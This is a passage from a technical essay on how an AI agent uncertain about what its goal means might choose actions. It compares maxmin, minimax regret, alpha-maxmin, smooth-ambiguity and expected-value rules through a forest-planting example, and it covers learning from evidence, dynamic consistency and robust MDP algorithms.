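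They also deny that results like Hedden's count against a comparison. When the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere, the enormous stakes were no reason to think that this disaster would be less bad if it happened. On their account, an option's moral value is a real quantity, like an object's mass, so two theories can rank everything identically and still differ in how much is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks how anyone could get evidence for one such theory over the other.

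Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, distinguishes two problems. Theories may have different conceptions of moral value, and even theories with the same conception lack a shared scale. Makins suggests asking how much a person would want an option if a theory were true, instead of how much value the theory assigns to it. The forest agent could ask its designers how much they would want the cloning plan if they had meant stems, and how much they would want to avoid it if they had meant individuals. A common scale is more plausible here because the same people would give both answers, but they would have to be available.

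*Moral Uncertainty* discusses only how to compare differences in value and sets aside how to compare levels. Even if its account of differences succeeded completely, it would therefore support expected value and minimax regret, but not maxmin, alpha-maxmin or the smooth rule.

### Familiar outcomes as a common scale

Translations have an advantage over rival moral theories, because they all restate the same old goal. Let U be the old utility function, and call an outcome familiar if the old model described it adequately. Every translation should rank familiar outcomes, and lotteries over them, as U did. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, translation i must then equal kᵢU + bᵢ on those outcomes, for some positive kᵢ. Two familiar outcomes x and y, with y better than x, are enough to determine both constants:

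kᵢ = [uᵢ(y) - uᵢ(x)] / [U(y) - U(x)] and bᵢ = uᵢ(x) - kᵢU(x).

If the agent subtracts bᵢ from every value under translation i and divides the result by kᵢ, each familiar outcome has the same value under every translation.

In the forest, x could be a bare hillside and y a hillside with 100 seed-grown trees. Each hillside has as many stems as individuals, so let x be worth 0 and y be worth 10 under both T1 and T2. One unit then represents ten stems under T1 and ten individuals under T2. Suppose the cloning plan removes 20 seed-grown trees and plants 120 cuttings from a tree that already grows elsewhere in the forest. The forest gains 100 stems and loses 20 individuals, so the plan is worth +10 under T1 and -2 under T2. Multiplying T2 by 10 would make the hillside with 100 trees worth 10 under T1 and 100 under T2. Adding 5 to T2 instead would make the bare hillside worth 0 under T1 and 5 under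 T2.

Familiar outcomes also provide the overlap that Puppe and Schlag require, since x and y have the same two values under every translation. They can also serve as the constant acts in Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms, because the agent knows what they are worth without knowing which translation is correct.

Philosophers have tried to compare moral theories through shared judgements of this kind, and *Moral Uncertainty* gives an example of how this can fail. A drug would give Annie and Betty nine more years of life each. Utilitarians and prioritarians agree that saving both is twice as good as saving one, but if the value of saving one is used as a common unit, the conversion rate between the theories depends on the women's age. Suppose prioritarians value a life at the square root of its length. If the women are 16, saving one is worth 9 to a utilitarian and √25 - √16 = 1 to a prioritarian,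 so one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units. If they are 64, saving one is still worth 9 to a utilitarian but √73 - √64, or about 0.54, to a prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals about 17 utilitarian units.

The two theories agree about each pair of equal lives but disagree about how a younger life compares with an older one. Translations of a single goal agree about how all familiar outcomes compare with one another, so every pair of those outcomes gives the same scale.

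A similar problem can arise with three theories when each pair shares a different value. *Rationality and Moral Risk* (Tarsney 2017) proposes comparing theories through their content, including the values they share. Suppose one theory treats a unit of pleasure as worth one of knowledge, a second treats a unit of knowledge as worth one of beauty, and a third treats a unit of beauty as worth two of pleasure. If each value is worth the same under every theory, a unit of pleasure must be worth two units of pleasure. Tarsney replies that someone with these beliefs needs to explain why a value should be worth more under one theory than another. Translations avoid the contradiction if they all agree about the same familiar outcomes, but not if each pair agrees about a different set.

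A sceptic can still object that two views can rank everything the same way but differ in how much is at stake. *Moral Uncertainty* describes a woman who cares more about her family than about strangers and then decides that everyone matters equally. She could come to value her family only as much as she valued strangers, or value strangers as much as she valued her family. The two views give the same ranking, but more is at stake under the second. This objection seems weaker for the forest agent. Its designers scored the seed-grown woodland once, and how much they valued it presumably did not depend on what they would later say about clones.

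The familiar zero may differ from the status quo. Suppose the forest already contains clonal groves with 40 more stems than individuals, so the present forest is worth 4 less under T2 than under T1. Keeping this gap, instead of setting the status quo to 0 under both, makes the smooth agent stop cloning. It also makes a maxmin agent that would otherwise have refused to thin the groves put a third of its effort into thinning, because the forest starts out worth less under T2. Minimax regret leads to the same choices with either zero. Designers who prefer to set the status quo to 0 can still use familiar outcomes to fix the unit, but bare ground would no longer have the same value under both translations, so it could not serve as a constant act.

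A common scale also does not exclude far-fetched translations. A translation that counted every root shoot, however small, and valued the cloning plan at 10,000 would still give the same values as T1 and T2 to bare ground and to any seed-grown woodland without root shoots.

The method becomes less reliable when the translations agree only approximately, as they may if the agent builds them by fitting one model to another. If x and y differ in value by 1 and each value could be off by 0.1, the measured difference could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2. A plan that is really worth 10 could then score between about 8 and 12.5. Choosing reference outcomes that are further apart in value reduces this error.

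If all the familiar outcomes have the same value, they fix a zero but not a unit. This could happen if the agent's goal was to prevent forest fires and its old model covered only forests that never burned. In the most drastic crises, such as the one de Blanc described, no familiar outcome may remain. The agent could still set the status quo to 0, which would let a maxmin agent accept or reject a plan. The other three rules would also need a unit, which would have to come from the agent's designers or from a convention such as equal variances.

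## How the rules respond to evidence and to sequences of choices

So far the forest agent has chosen once, using only what it already knew. But an agent can often gather evidence before it acts, and it usually makes many decisions in a row. The four rules use evidence very differently, and most of them can lead an agent to abandon a plan it made under the same rule.

### A signal about the correct translation

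Suppose the agent finds notes from its designers' early meetings. The notes point to either "stems" or "individuals", and they are right 75% of the time, whichever translation is correct. The agent can now plan to put a share s of its effort into cloning if the notes point to "stems" and a share i if they point to "individuals". This plan is worth 10(0.75s + 0.25i) under T1 and -2(0.25s + 0.75i) under T2.

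Planting only on "stems" (s = 1, i = 0) is worth 7.5 under T1 and -0.5 under T2. A maxmin agent that allows every weighting rejects this plan, because doing nothing has a worst value of 0. If the notes were 99% accurate, the plan would be worth 9.9 and -0.02, and the agent would still reject it. If the notes were perfect, the plan would be worth 10 and 0, and the agent would be indifferent between the plan and doing nothing.

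The maxmin agent refuses because its weight on T1 can be 0. If the lowest weight allowed is above 1/16, it plants after "stems". For example, an agent with weights from 0.1 to 0.9 rejects the cloning plan without evidence but accepts it once the notes favour T1. With 99% accuracy, any lowest weight above about 0.002 is enough for it to plant.

Minimax regret responds to the notes even when every weighting is allowed. With s = 1, the regret is 2.5(1 - i) under T1 and 0.5 + 1.5i under T2. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at i = 0.5, so the agent puts in full effort when the note reads "stems" and half effort when it reads "individuals". Its largest regret falls from 1.67 to 1.25. If the notes were 99% accurate, it would put in only 4% effort after "individuals", and its largest regret would be about 0.1.

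An alpha-maxmin agent plants after either message if α is below 0.625, only after "stems" if α is between 0.625 and 0.94, and never if α is higher. With equal weights and λ = 0.5, a smooth agent plans to put in 68% of its effort after "stems" and none after "individuals". An expected-value maximiser with equal weights plants after either message, because even after "individuals" its weight on T1 is 0.25, above the threshold of 1/6. The notes would have to be more than 83% accurate to change its choice.

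### When maxmin ignores all data

Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026) show in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* that ignoring evidence is often optimal under maxmin. They consider a policy maker who sees noisy data and then decides what share of a population gets a new policy, while the rest stay with the status quo. They prove that ignoring the data and keeping the status quo is optimal under maxmin if the status quo's lowest possible value is the same whether we consider all states of the world or only those in which the new policy is no better.

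The proof starts with the states where the new policy is no better than the status quo. Adopting it there can't raise welfare above the status quo's value, so no way of using the data can guarantee more than the status quo's lowest value in those states. Keeping the status quo guarantees its lowest value over all states, which by assumption is the same number.

The condition always holds if the status quo has the same value in every state and the new policy is no better in at least one. The forest agent meets both requirements because the status quo is worth 0 under both translations and planting is worse under T2. The condition does not depend on how accurate the notes are, so raising their accuracy from 75% to 99% makes no difference.

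Moving the zero point can make the same agent use the notes. If every T2 value is 5 higher, the status quo is worth 0 under T1 and 5 under T2. Its lowest value now occurs only under T1, where planting helps, and the condition fails. The maxmin agent then puts in 62.5% of its effort after "stems" and none after "individuals", which guarantees about 4.7, compared with at most 4.2 without the notes.

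Jessica Taylor's proposal for a minimax AI includes an example in which a maxmin AI does learn from evidence. The AI has two candidate utility functions and three possible outcomes. One outcome is worth 5 under the first function and 0 under the second, another is worth 0 under the first and 5 under the second, and a compromise is worth 3 under both. Before choosing, the AI sees an observation that indicates the correct function 75% of the time. Choosing the best outcome under the indicated function gives an expected 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 whichever function is correct. That is more than the 3 it would get by always taking the compromise, so following the observation is the maxmin choice.

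In the forest, doing nothing guarantees 0, which is also the most the agent can get under T2, so evidence can't raise the guaranteed value. Evidence can raise it in Taylor's example, where the compromise guarantees 3 but the AI could get 5 under either function if it knew which one was correct. Evidence would no longer help if the AI also considered a third function possible, on which the compromise is worth 3 and the other outcomes are worth 0. No policy could then guarantee more than 3, and the AI would ignore the observation.

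Giving the forest agent the option of thinning the clonal groves, worth -2 under T1 and +10 under T2, also makes it start to learn. Without the notes, a maxmin agent splits its effort between cloning and thinning and gets 4. With them, it clones after "stems", thins after "individuals", and gets an expected 0.75 × 10 - 0.25 × 2 = 7 under either translation. A designer who wants a maxmin agent to use evidence about its goal must therefore give it something worthwhile to do under every translation it considers possible.

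### Data that cannot settle the choice

The notes were at least more likely to say "stems" if the designers meant stems. Montiel Olea and colleagues mainly study harder cases, where even unlimited data might not reveal whether a new policy is better. For example, a government may know how a policy worked in another country but not how much the effect would differ at home.

The data follow a normal distribution whose mean μ depends on the state of the world. Throughout some open region of values of μ, the new policy could be either better or worse than the status quo. Under this condition, they prove that every decision rule is admissible, meaning that no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in at least one.

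To see why, suppose some rule d′ is at least as good as a rule d in every state. Take any μ in the region. If d′ adopted the policy more often than d on average, it would do worse in the state where the policy is harmful. If it adopted the policy less often, it would do worse in the state where the policy is beneficial. So the two rules must have the same average adoption at every μ in the region. For normally distributed data, this requires them to respond identically to practically all data, so d′ can't improve on d.

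If the agent's evidence is equally likely under both translations, we can't use the common method of rejecting bad rules by showing that they are inadmissible. Even a rule as odd as planting only after a harsh winter would be admissible. When the evidence does bear on which translation is right, some rules are clearly wasteful. For example, a forest agent that planted only after "individuals" would get 2.5 under T1 and -1.5 under T2. It could get the same 2.5 under T1 and lose only 0.17 under T2 by putting in a third of its effort after "stems".

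Minimax regret narrows the choice but may not identify a single rule. In the simplest version of the government's problem, the government has an estimate from one other country with a standard error of σ, and the effect at home could differ from the effect there by up to k in either direction. If k is at most about 1.25σ, adopting the policy whenever the estimate is positive minimises the largest regret. If k is larger, no rule that adopts the policy whenever the estimate exceeds a cut-off does so. Infinitely many other rules do, and all the known ones give the policy to only part of the population for some estimates.

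The reason is clearest when the true effect abroad is 0. The effect at home could then be k or -k, and the data would look the same. If a rule adopts the policy for a share q of the population on average, its regret is k(1 - q) when the effect at home is k and kq when it is -k, so its largest regret is at least k/2. A rule achieves this minimum if q is one half when the effect abroad is 0 and its regret is at most k/2 everywhere else. Many rules do so by raising the share gradually as the estimate rises. A cut-off at 0 reacts too sharply because, if the effect abroad is slightly negative, the government would adopt the policy noticeably less than half the time, even though the policy could still gain almost k at home.

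These equally good rules can lead to different decisions. In an illustration based on an earlier empirical example, with σ = 3.9 and k = 18.75, if the estimate is 19, everyone gets the policy under one optimal rule and about 91% of people get it under another. Montiel Olea and colleagues suggest choosing the rule that divides the population for the narrowest range of estimates. Under this rule, the share of people who get the policy rises linearly from 0 to 1 as the estimate increases, and the government divides the population only if the estimate leaves the sign of the effect at home in doubt.

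The forest agent has a simple version of the same problem. If last winter was equally likely to be mild or harsh under either translation, the agent could plant 83% whatever the weather, or 100% after a mild winter and 67% after a harsh one. Both plans have a largest regret of 1.67. Its designers might reasonably want a tie-breaking rule that ignores the weather.

### Learning from partial action

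An agent can also produce evidence by acting. Manski argues for dividing a population between an old treatment and a new one, and *Adaptive partial policy innovation* (Manski, 2008) extends this argument to a series of cohorts. Under its adaptive minimax-regret criterion, the planner applies minimax regret to each cohort using the knowledge available at the time. When it is unclear which treatment is better, the planner gives each to part of the cohort, unless there are large fixed costs or an ethical objection to treating similar people differently. The planner then learns about the new treatment by comparing the two groups, which helps later cohorts.

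In Manski's school example, the district enrols 32.5% of pupils in a summer programme that could produce an average of 0 to 4 grades, compared with 2.7 without it. If the first cohort's results narrow that range to between 2 and 3.4, the district should enrol (3.4 - 2.7)/(3.4 - 2), or half, of the next cohort. If later results put the whole range above 2.7, it should enrol everyone. The district never sacrifices one cohort for the next, because it chooses each share to benefit the pupils it is currently treating.

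An institution that keeps the status quo until someone proves a new policy better may never get that proof. In *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity*, Manski counts this as a drawback of deferring to the status quo. A maxmin agent that allows every weighting has the same problem, since it plants nothing and so sees no results.

However, planting some aspen helps resolve doubt about a goal only if the results are evidence about which translation is correct. The agent would learn how many cuttings survive and how far their roots spread, which might change its estimates of 10 and -2. But T1 and T2 differ only in the value they assign to what grows on the hillside, so these results wouldn't show which one is correct.

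People's reactions could provide the missing evidence. If the designers walked over the first cloned hillside and complained that it was all one tree, their complaint would be evidence for T2. The agent could treat their verdict like the notes from the early meetings. Their reaction is informative only if it depends on what they meant. Designers who did not realise that the trees were clones might approve under either translation, and the agent would then learn nothing from their approval. Asking them about clones directly might be more informative and would not require planting anything.

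### Updating the candidate set

When evidence arrives, an agent with a single set of weights can update it by Bayes' rule. With a range of weights, the usual method is to update every set in the range separately. A weight of 0.1 on T1 rises to 0.25 if the agent hears "stems" from one source, and to 0.75 if it hears "stems" from three independent sources. But weights of 0 and 1 never change, so an agent that starts by allowing every weighting still allows every weighting after the update.

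Halpern and Leung illustrate the problem with their delivery robot, which has broken either one or ten of its 1,000 cupcakes. Suppose a passer-by tells it that the first 100 are intact. This is much more likely if only one is broken. But if the robot updates each hypothesis separately, one still implies that one cupcake is broken and the other that ten are. The updated set contains no record that the ten-cupcake hypothesis has become less plausible, and the same would be true if the first 990 were intact.

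Under their weighted rule, the robot instead multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the weights so that the highest is 1. The chance that the first 100 cupcakes are intact is 0.9 if one is broken and about 0.35 if ten are, so the weight on ten broken cupcakes falls from 1 to about 0.39. The largest weighted regret of carrying on falls from 10,000 to about 3,900. This is less than the 4,999 for stopping to check, so the robot carries on.

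In the forest example, hearing "stems" reduces the weight on T2 to 1/3, and hearing "individuals" does the same to the weight on T1. The agent then puts in 94% of its effort after "stems" and 62% after "individuals". If the signals keep coming from a stable source, the weight on the correct hypothesis almost certainly approaches 1 and the other weights approach 0, so the agent eventually acts like an expected-value maximiser. Halpern and Leung warn that the method is unsuitable if the source keeps changing, as when someone tosses a different coin each time.

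They also describe an approach by Epstein and the economist Martin Schneider, in which the agent discards a hypothesis once its likelihood falls too far below that of the best one. This would let a maxmin agent learn. If the forest agent discarded any translation whose likelihood was less than a twentieth of its rival's, it would drop T2 after hearing "stems" from three independent sources, because T1 would then be 27 times as likely to have produced the evidence. The designers would have to choose the cut-off, and a translation discarded by mistake would no longer restrain the agent.

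Another problem with alpha-maxmin is that different combinations of α and a set of distributions can produce the same choices. Frick and colleagues give an example with three states. One agent has α = 0.75 and thinks the probability of state 1 is between 1/6 and 5/6. Another has α = 1 and thinks it is between 1/3 and 2/3. Both regard states 2 and 3 as equally likely. They make identical choices. For example, each assigns a value of 1/3 to a bet that pays 1 in state 1.

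Now both learn that state 3 is false. After they update each distribution separately, the first agent's probability for state 1 ranges from 2/7 to 10/11, and the second's from 1/2 to 4/5. The bet is worth about 0.44 to the first agent and 0.5 to the second. If someone offered a sure 0.47 instead, the first would take it and the second would keep the bet, a disagreement that their earlier choices did not reveal.

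Frick and colleagues' remedy, which is to observe the agent's unanimity ranking as well, also works here. They give an axiom connecting that ranking with the agent's choices after it learns something, and show that an agent satisfying the axiom updates each distribution separately. The problem would affect designers who inferred α from their own bets, because those bets might fit several agents that would learn differently. It doesn't arise when designers write α and the set of distributions into the agent directly.

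### How an agent can abandon its own plan

An agent that has chosen a method of updating may still depart from its plans. Suppose each forest agent plans its response to the notes in advance, then reads them, updates every weighting separately and applies its rule again. The table compares each agent's planned shares of effort with the shares it chooses after reading.

| Rule | Planned for "stems" | Planned for "individuals" | Chosen after "stems" | Chosen after "individuals" |
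|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, equal weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Maxmin, every weighting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maxmin, weights 0.1 to 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Minimax regret | 1 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Alpha-maxmin, α = 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smooth, λ = 0.5 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

The minimax regret agent intended to use the notes but ignores them, so its largest regret is 1.67 again instead of 1.25. The alpha-maxmin agent intended to plant after "stems" but then refuses. The smooth agent uses the notes, but less than it planned.

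An agent using maxmin keeps to its plans in this example but not in general. In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) use an urn with 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in an unknown mix. In one version of their problem, someone draws a ball and announces whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent wins 10. Otherwise, the agent must bet on black or red, and a correct bet wins 10.

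| Plan if the ball is not yellow | Black | Red | Yellow | Worst expected value before the draw | Worst expected value after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on black | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Bet on red | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.7 | 0 |

Before the draw, planning to bet on red is attractive because red and yellow together make up exactly two thirds of the balls. Once the agent knows that the ball isn't yellow, that guarantee no longer holds. All 80 of the red and yellow balls might have been yellow, in which case this one must be black, so the maxmin agent switches to black. An agent with three translations could change its plan in the same way after its designers ruled one of them out.

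Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that such reversals make aversion to ambiguity irrational. They regard a choice as rational if the person would still stand by it after having its consequences explained, and they think few people would stand by these choices. An agent that does not foresee its change of mind will pay a small fee to play this game rather than accept a free bet that wins on black or yellow. It then switches to black and holds that same bet minus the fee, so it is worse off whatever ball is drawn.

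An agent that foresees the change can avoid this trap, but it may then refuse free information. Without hearing whether the ball was yellow, it would bet on red and keep a worst expected value of 6.7. Hearing the announcement would lead it to bet on black and get 3.3. It would therefore give up as much as 3.3 to stay uninformed.

The agent could also stick to its original plan. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that its choices would depend on sunk costs. Suppose yellow pays nothing unless the agent spends 3 beforehand to raise that prize to 10. Its best plan is to bet on red if it spends the money and on black if it doesn't. After learning that the ball isn't yellow, the agent therefore bets differently in the two cases, although the possible balls are the same and the payment has lowered the prizes for red and black equally.

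Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed an updating method that preserves the original plan by dropping the distributions that would overturn it. In this example, an agent that had paid would put the chance of red between 1/3 and 2/3, while one that had not paid would put it between 0 and 2/3. Al-Najjar and Weinstein see no good reason for the same announcement to lead to different beliefs. Their criticism covers maxmin and smooth ambiguity but leaves aside minimax regret and Bewley's theory.

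### What an agent must give up to be consistent

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that these results reflect a trade-off rather than a failure of rationality. A theorist might want three things from a theory: that it allows every attitude to ambiguity, that the agent's choices depend only on what can still happen (consequentialism), and that the agent carries out its plans (dynamic consistency). Siniscalchi argues that a theory can have any two of these in full but not all three. He agrees that an agent should not unknowingly end up with a worse option, but sees nothing irrational in an agent that predicts its own behaviour and plans around it.

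On this view, an agent that refuses information gives it up in order to commit itself to a plan. If it could commit without refusing, information would never hurt it, because it could always commit to a plan that ignored the information. Siniscalchi changes the example so that the agent must also bet when the ball is yellow, choosing between a bet that wins on black or yellow and one that wins only on red. Without the announcement, the best expected value it can guarantee is 3.3. With the announcement and the ability to commit, it can plan to bet on red if the ball isn't yellow and on yellow if it is, which guarantees 6.7. If it can't commit, it will switch from red to black and guarantee only 3.3, so the announcement is worth nothing to it.

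Another response is to restrict the agent's set of distributions. *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko, 2022) explains that Epstein and Schneider found exactly which sets let a maxmin agent satisfy both consequentialism and dynamic consistency for a given sequence of information. They call these sets rectangular. A rectangular set contains every distribution formed by combining any probability the agent allows for the announcement, any distribution it allows given one announcement, and any it allows given the other.

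The agent's set of probabilities for the urn fails this test. The chance that the ball is not yellow and the chance that it is black, given that it is not yellow, can each be as low as 1/3. Multiplying them gives black a chance of 1/9, but the agent knows that the chance is 1/3. If the agent adds all the missing combinations, its range for black becomes 1/9 to 1. It then plans from the start to bet on black, and does so. But its beliefs no longer include the one fact it knew about the urn, that exactly a third of the balls are black. Al-Najjar and Weinstein add that a set that passes the test for one sequence of information can fail it for another.

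Consistency is even harder to achieve under the smooth rule. Savochkin and colleagues prove that, for a given two-stage problem, a smooth agent with a strictly concave φ can have both properties in only three cases. In the first, there is no ambiguity about which message will arrive. In the second, there is no ambiguity about what follows once the message arrives. In the third, φ is exponential and the agent's beliefs meet a further condition, roughly that its ranking of options after a message does not depend on how likely it thought that message was.

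An exponential φ is therefore not enough to make the smooth agent consistent, as the table of the forest agents' plans shows. The agent could become consistent by applying φ to the value of each possible result instead of to each translation's average over the two messages. It would then plan shares of 0.45 and 0.09 and carry them out. But it would be as cautious about bad luck with the notes as about the meaning of its goal, and the smooth rule was meant to treat these differently.

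Minimax regret has a further complication, because regret depends on the available options, and these change over time. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, use it to explain procrastination. A student has an exam in two days and doesn't know whether it will be easy or hard. With numbers that fit their conditions, the student's plans might have these values:

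| Plan | Easy exam | Hard exam | Largest regret on day one | Largest regret on day two, ignoring the lost option | Largest regret on day two, counting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 0 | 6 | 5 | not available | not available |
| Play, then study | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Play both days | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

On day one, the student decides to play that day and study the next. By day two, studying on both days is no longer possible. If the student leaves that option out of the comparison, playing again has the smaller regret, so the student never studies. If the student still measures regret against it, studying has the smaller regret, so the student follows the original plan.

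Halpern and Leung prove that an agent that keeps lost options in the comparison never reverses a plan as long as it learns nothing new. If it does learn something, it generally still has to keep them to avoid reversals, but keeping them is no longer enough. The forest agent, for example, reverses its plan after reading the notes even though it has lost no options. Halpern and Leung give a condition similar to rectangularity that prevents such reversals. They also report a result by Takashi Hayashi that an agent that drops lost options can avoid reversals only if it has a single probability distribution at every stage after the first.

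Consequentialism forbids measuring regret against something that can no longer happen. The economist Nehring, in another reply to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, defends this sort of dependence on what can no longer happen. He argues that rational choice under ambiguity aims at robustness, which depends on context, so such choice may legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions.

The designers of an AI can have the agent choose a complete policy at the start and then follow it, as Taylor's formula does. A person at an urn may lack this option. In the forest, it would preserve the minimax regret agent's lower regret of 1.25. But the agent would have to work out in advance its response to every possible message, including many that never arrive and some it can't yet describe. If it later learns something about trees that suggests a third translation, its policy will contain no response, and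 it will have to apply its rule again with a new candidate set.

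## Computing the rules, and what tests have found

An agent that commits to a complete policy at the start must be able to compute it. The cloning plan took a few lines of algebra because the agent had only one number to choose, a share of effort. Managing a real forest would involve thousands of decisions, each affecting what the agent could do next. Computer scientists have methods for such problems, but most of their work and nearly all the tests concern maxmin and minimax regret.

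### Planning with several reward functions

The standard model of linked decisions is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting distribution, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step (Grand-Clément, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, 2026). A reward that arrives one step later is worth γ times as much, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total discounted reward. The forest agent has one set of states, actions and probabilities, but a different reward function for each translation.

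A change of variables makes this problem much easier. A policy's visitation frequency f(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. For example, if γ is 0.9 and the agent clones aspen every season, the frequency of cloning is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ..., or 10. If a season of cloning earns 1 under T1 and loses 0.2 under T2, this policy is worth 10 under T1 and -2 under T2, like the original plan. An agent that clones with probability a each season gets 10a and -2a.

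In general, a policy's value under a reward function r is the sum of r(s, a)f(s, a) over all states and actions, or r·f for short. The possible frequencies are the non-negative ones that satisfy one linear equation for each state s:

Σ f(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) f(s′, a′).

The sum on the left runs over actions and counts visits to s. On the right, p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, and the sum over all s′ and a′ counts arrivals in s.

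With a list of K translations, a maxmin agent chooses f and a number t to make t as large as possible, subject to these equations and to t ≤ rᵢ·f for every translation i. This is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. A minimax regret agent first finds the best value Vᵢ under each translation. It then chooses f to make δ as small as possible, subject to Vᵢ - rᵢ·f ≤ δ for every i. In the forest example, V₁ is 10 and V₂ is 0, so the constraints are 10 - 10a ≤ δ and 2a ≤ δ, and δ is smallest at a = 0.83, as before.

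| Rule | What the agent solves with K translations |
|---|---|
| Expected value | one ordinary MDP, using the weighted average of the rewards |
| Maxmin | one linear program |
| Minimax regret | K ordinary MDPs, then one linear program |
| Alpha-maxmin | K linear programs |
| Smooth ambiguity | one concave maximisation |

Alpha-maxmin is hard to maximize because its best-case term is convex, so an agent that improves its policy in small steps may stop at one that is only locally best. If the list of translations is short, the agent can instead solve a linear program for each translation, assuming that translation gives the best value. The highest score it finds is the true maximum. The smooth rule doesn't have this problem because a weighted sum of concave functions of r·f is also concave, so any local maximum is a global one.

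These methods assume that the agent doesn't see its rewards as it acts. Grand-Clément gives an example with two actions, where one gives a reward of 1 per period and the other gives 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which. If it can't see the rewards, the best total it can guarantee is 5 when γ is 0.9, by choosing at random. If it can see them, it learns which action is better after one period and gets 9.5. The forest agent can't see its rewards, because planting doesn't reveal what "tree" meant.

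Uncertainty about transition probabilities is harder to handle than uncertainty about rewards, because a policy's value is not linear in those probabilities. The usual methods therefore assume that the probabilities can vary independently from state to state. If rewards and transitions are both uncertain, and rewards can depend on the next state, even finding the worst value of a single fixed policy can be NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. Grand-Clément credits ChatGPT with finding the proof.

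### Why regret does not split across time steps

Ordinary planners often use dynamic programming, working backwards from later decisions to earlier ones and solving each step separately. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, explain that this doesn't suit minimax regret because it would let an imaginary adversary choose a new reward function at each step, although the agent has only one correct goal.

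Suppose the forest agent can clone aspen this season, which is worth 10 under T1 and -2 under T2, and thin the clonal groves next season, which is worth -2 under T1 and 10 under T2. Doing both jobs is worth 8 under either translation. The best possible total is 10, from doing only the job that has positive value under the correct translation, so doing both has a regret of 2. If the agent instead adds up the largest regret for each season, it gets 2 for cloning (under T2) and 2 for thinning (under T1), a total of 4. That total would be right only if "tree" meant individuals this season and stems the next.

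With a list of translations, maxmin has the same problem. Each job has a worst value of -2, but doing both has a worst value of 8. Maxmin can be solved step by step when each reward has separate lower and upper bounds, because the worst case then puts every reward at its lower bound. Minimax regret can't be solved this way, because its worst case puts low rewards where the agent goes and high rewards where a better policy would have gone, and so depends on the whole policy.

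Some planners nevertheless approximate regret by adding up local regrets, which can work poorly. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, tested one such method on problems where the agent may be in any of several MDPs. In a problem about managing a device's power use, the method's policy had a maximum regret of 31.5, while 5.92 was achievable. In a disaster-rescue problem, the figures were 0.87 and 0.34.

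### When the candidate set is too large to list

Regan and Boutilier knew only a range for each reward, rather than a short list of possible reward functions. With 50 uncertain rewards, the set of possible reward functions is a box with 2⁵⁰ corners, or about 10¹⁵. Computing minimax regret requires a constraint for each corner, which is far too many to write down.

Their solution was to generate constraints only as the agent needs them:

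1. Find the policy f with the smallest largest regret against a short list of reward functions, using a linear program.
2. Search the whole box for the reward function under which f has the most regret.
3. If this regret is no larger than the linear program predicted, stop. Otherwise, add the new reward function to the list and repeat.

The search in step 2 takes the most computation. The adversary must choose a reward function r and its best policy g together, and the product r·g makes the problem non-convex. Regan and Boutilier rewrote it as a mixed-integer program, in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. It needs one such variable for each state-action pair, so the exact method was practical only for small MDPs. Letting these variables take fractional values made the search much faster, with an average error well under 10%. The agent could also stop early with a good policy, since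 most of the improvement came in the first few rounds.

Later methods are faster. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) presents one whose running time grows in proportion to the number of nondominated policies, which are those that would be optimal under some possible reward function.

Lutz and colleagues prove that minimising the largest regret over a finite set of MDPs is NP-hard when policies cannot randomise and can depend only on the current state. Their proof uses MDPs with different transitions, so it does not establish how hard the forest agent's problem is, since only the rewards differ there. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves further hardness results for minimax regret under uncertain transitions, including when the transitions can vary independently for each state and action.

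Hard problems can often be solved in practice. On a laptop with a five-minute limit, Lutz and colleagues' algorithm proved that it had found the best policy in 9 of 13 test problems, compared with 3 for an earlier exact method. Three of the 13 resemble the forest agent's situation, because the only uncertainty was about the costs of repairing and replacing a machine. The largest of these three had 501 states and 18 possible sets of costs, and took nine seconds.

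One of the simple methods tested on these three problems was to average the MDPs and solve the result. When only rewards differ, this is the same as maximising expected value with equal weights. The method's largest regret was 5% to 8% above the minimum, so minimax regret gave only slightly more protection than equal weighting on these problems.

Randomising could reduce the largest regret further. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) notes that an agent generally needs random policies to hedge between possible models. The forest agent needs them when it can't divide its effort.

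Lutz and colleagues also let designers prepare several policies in advance and choose among them once they know which MDP is correct. Adding a second policy reduced regret more than adding any later one, and eliminated it in two of the six kinds of problem. This could help designers who must approve an agent's policies early but expect to settle what its goal means before it acts.

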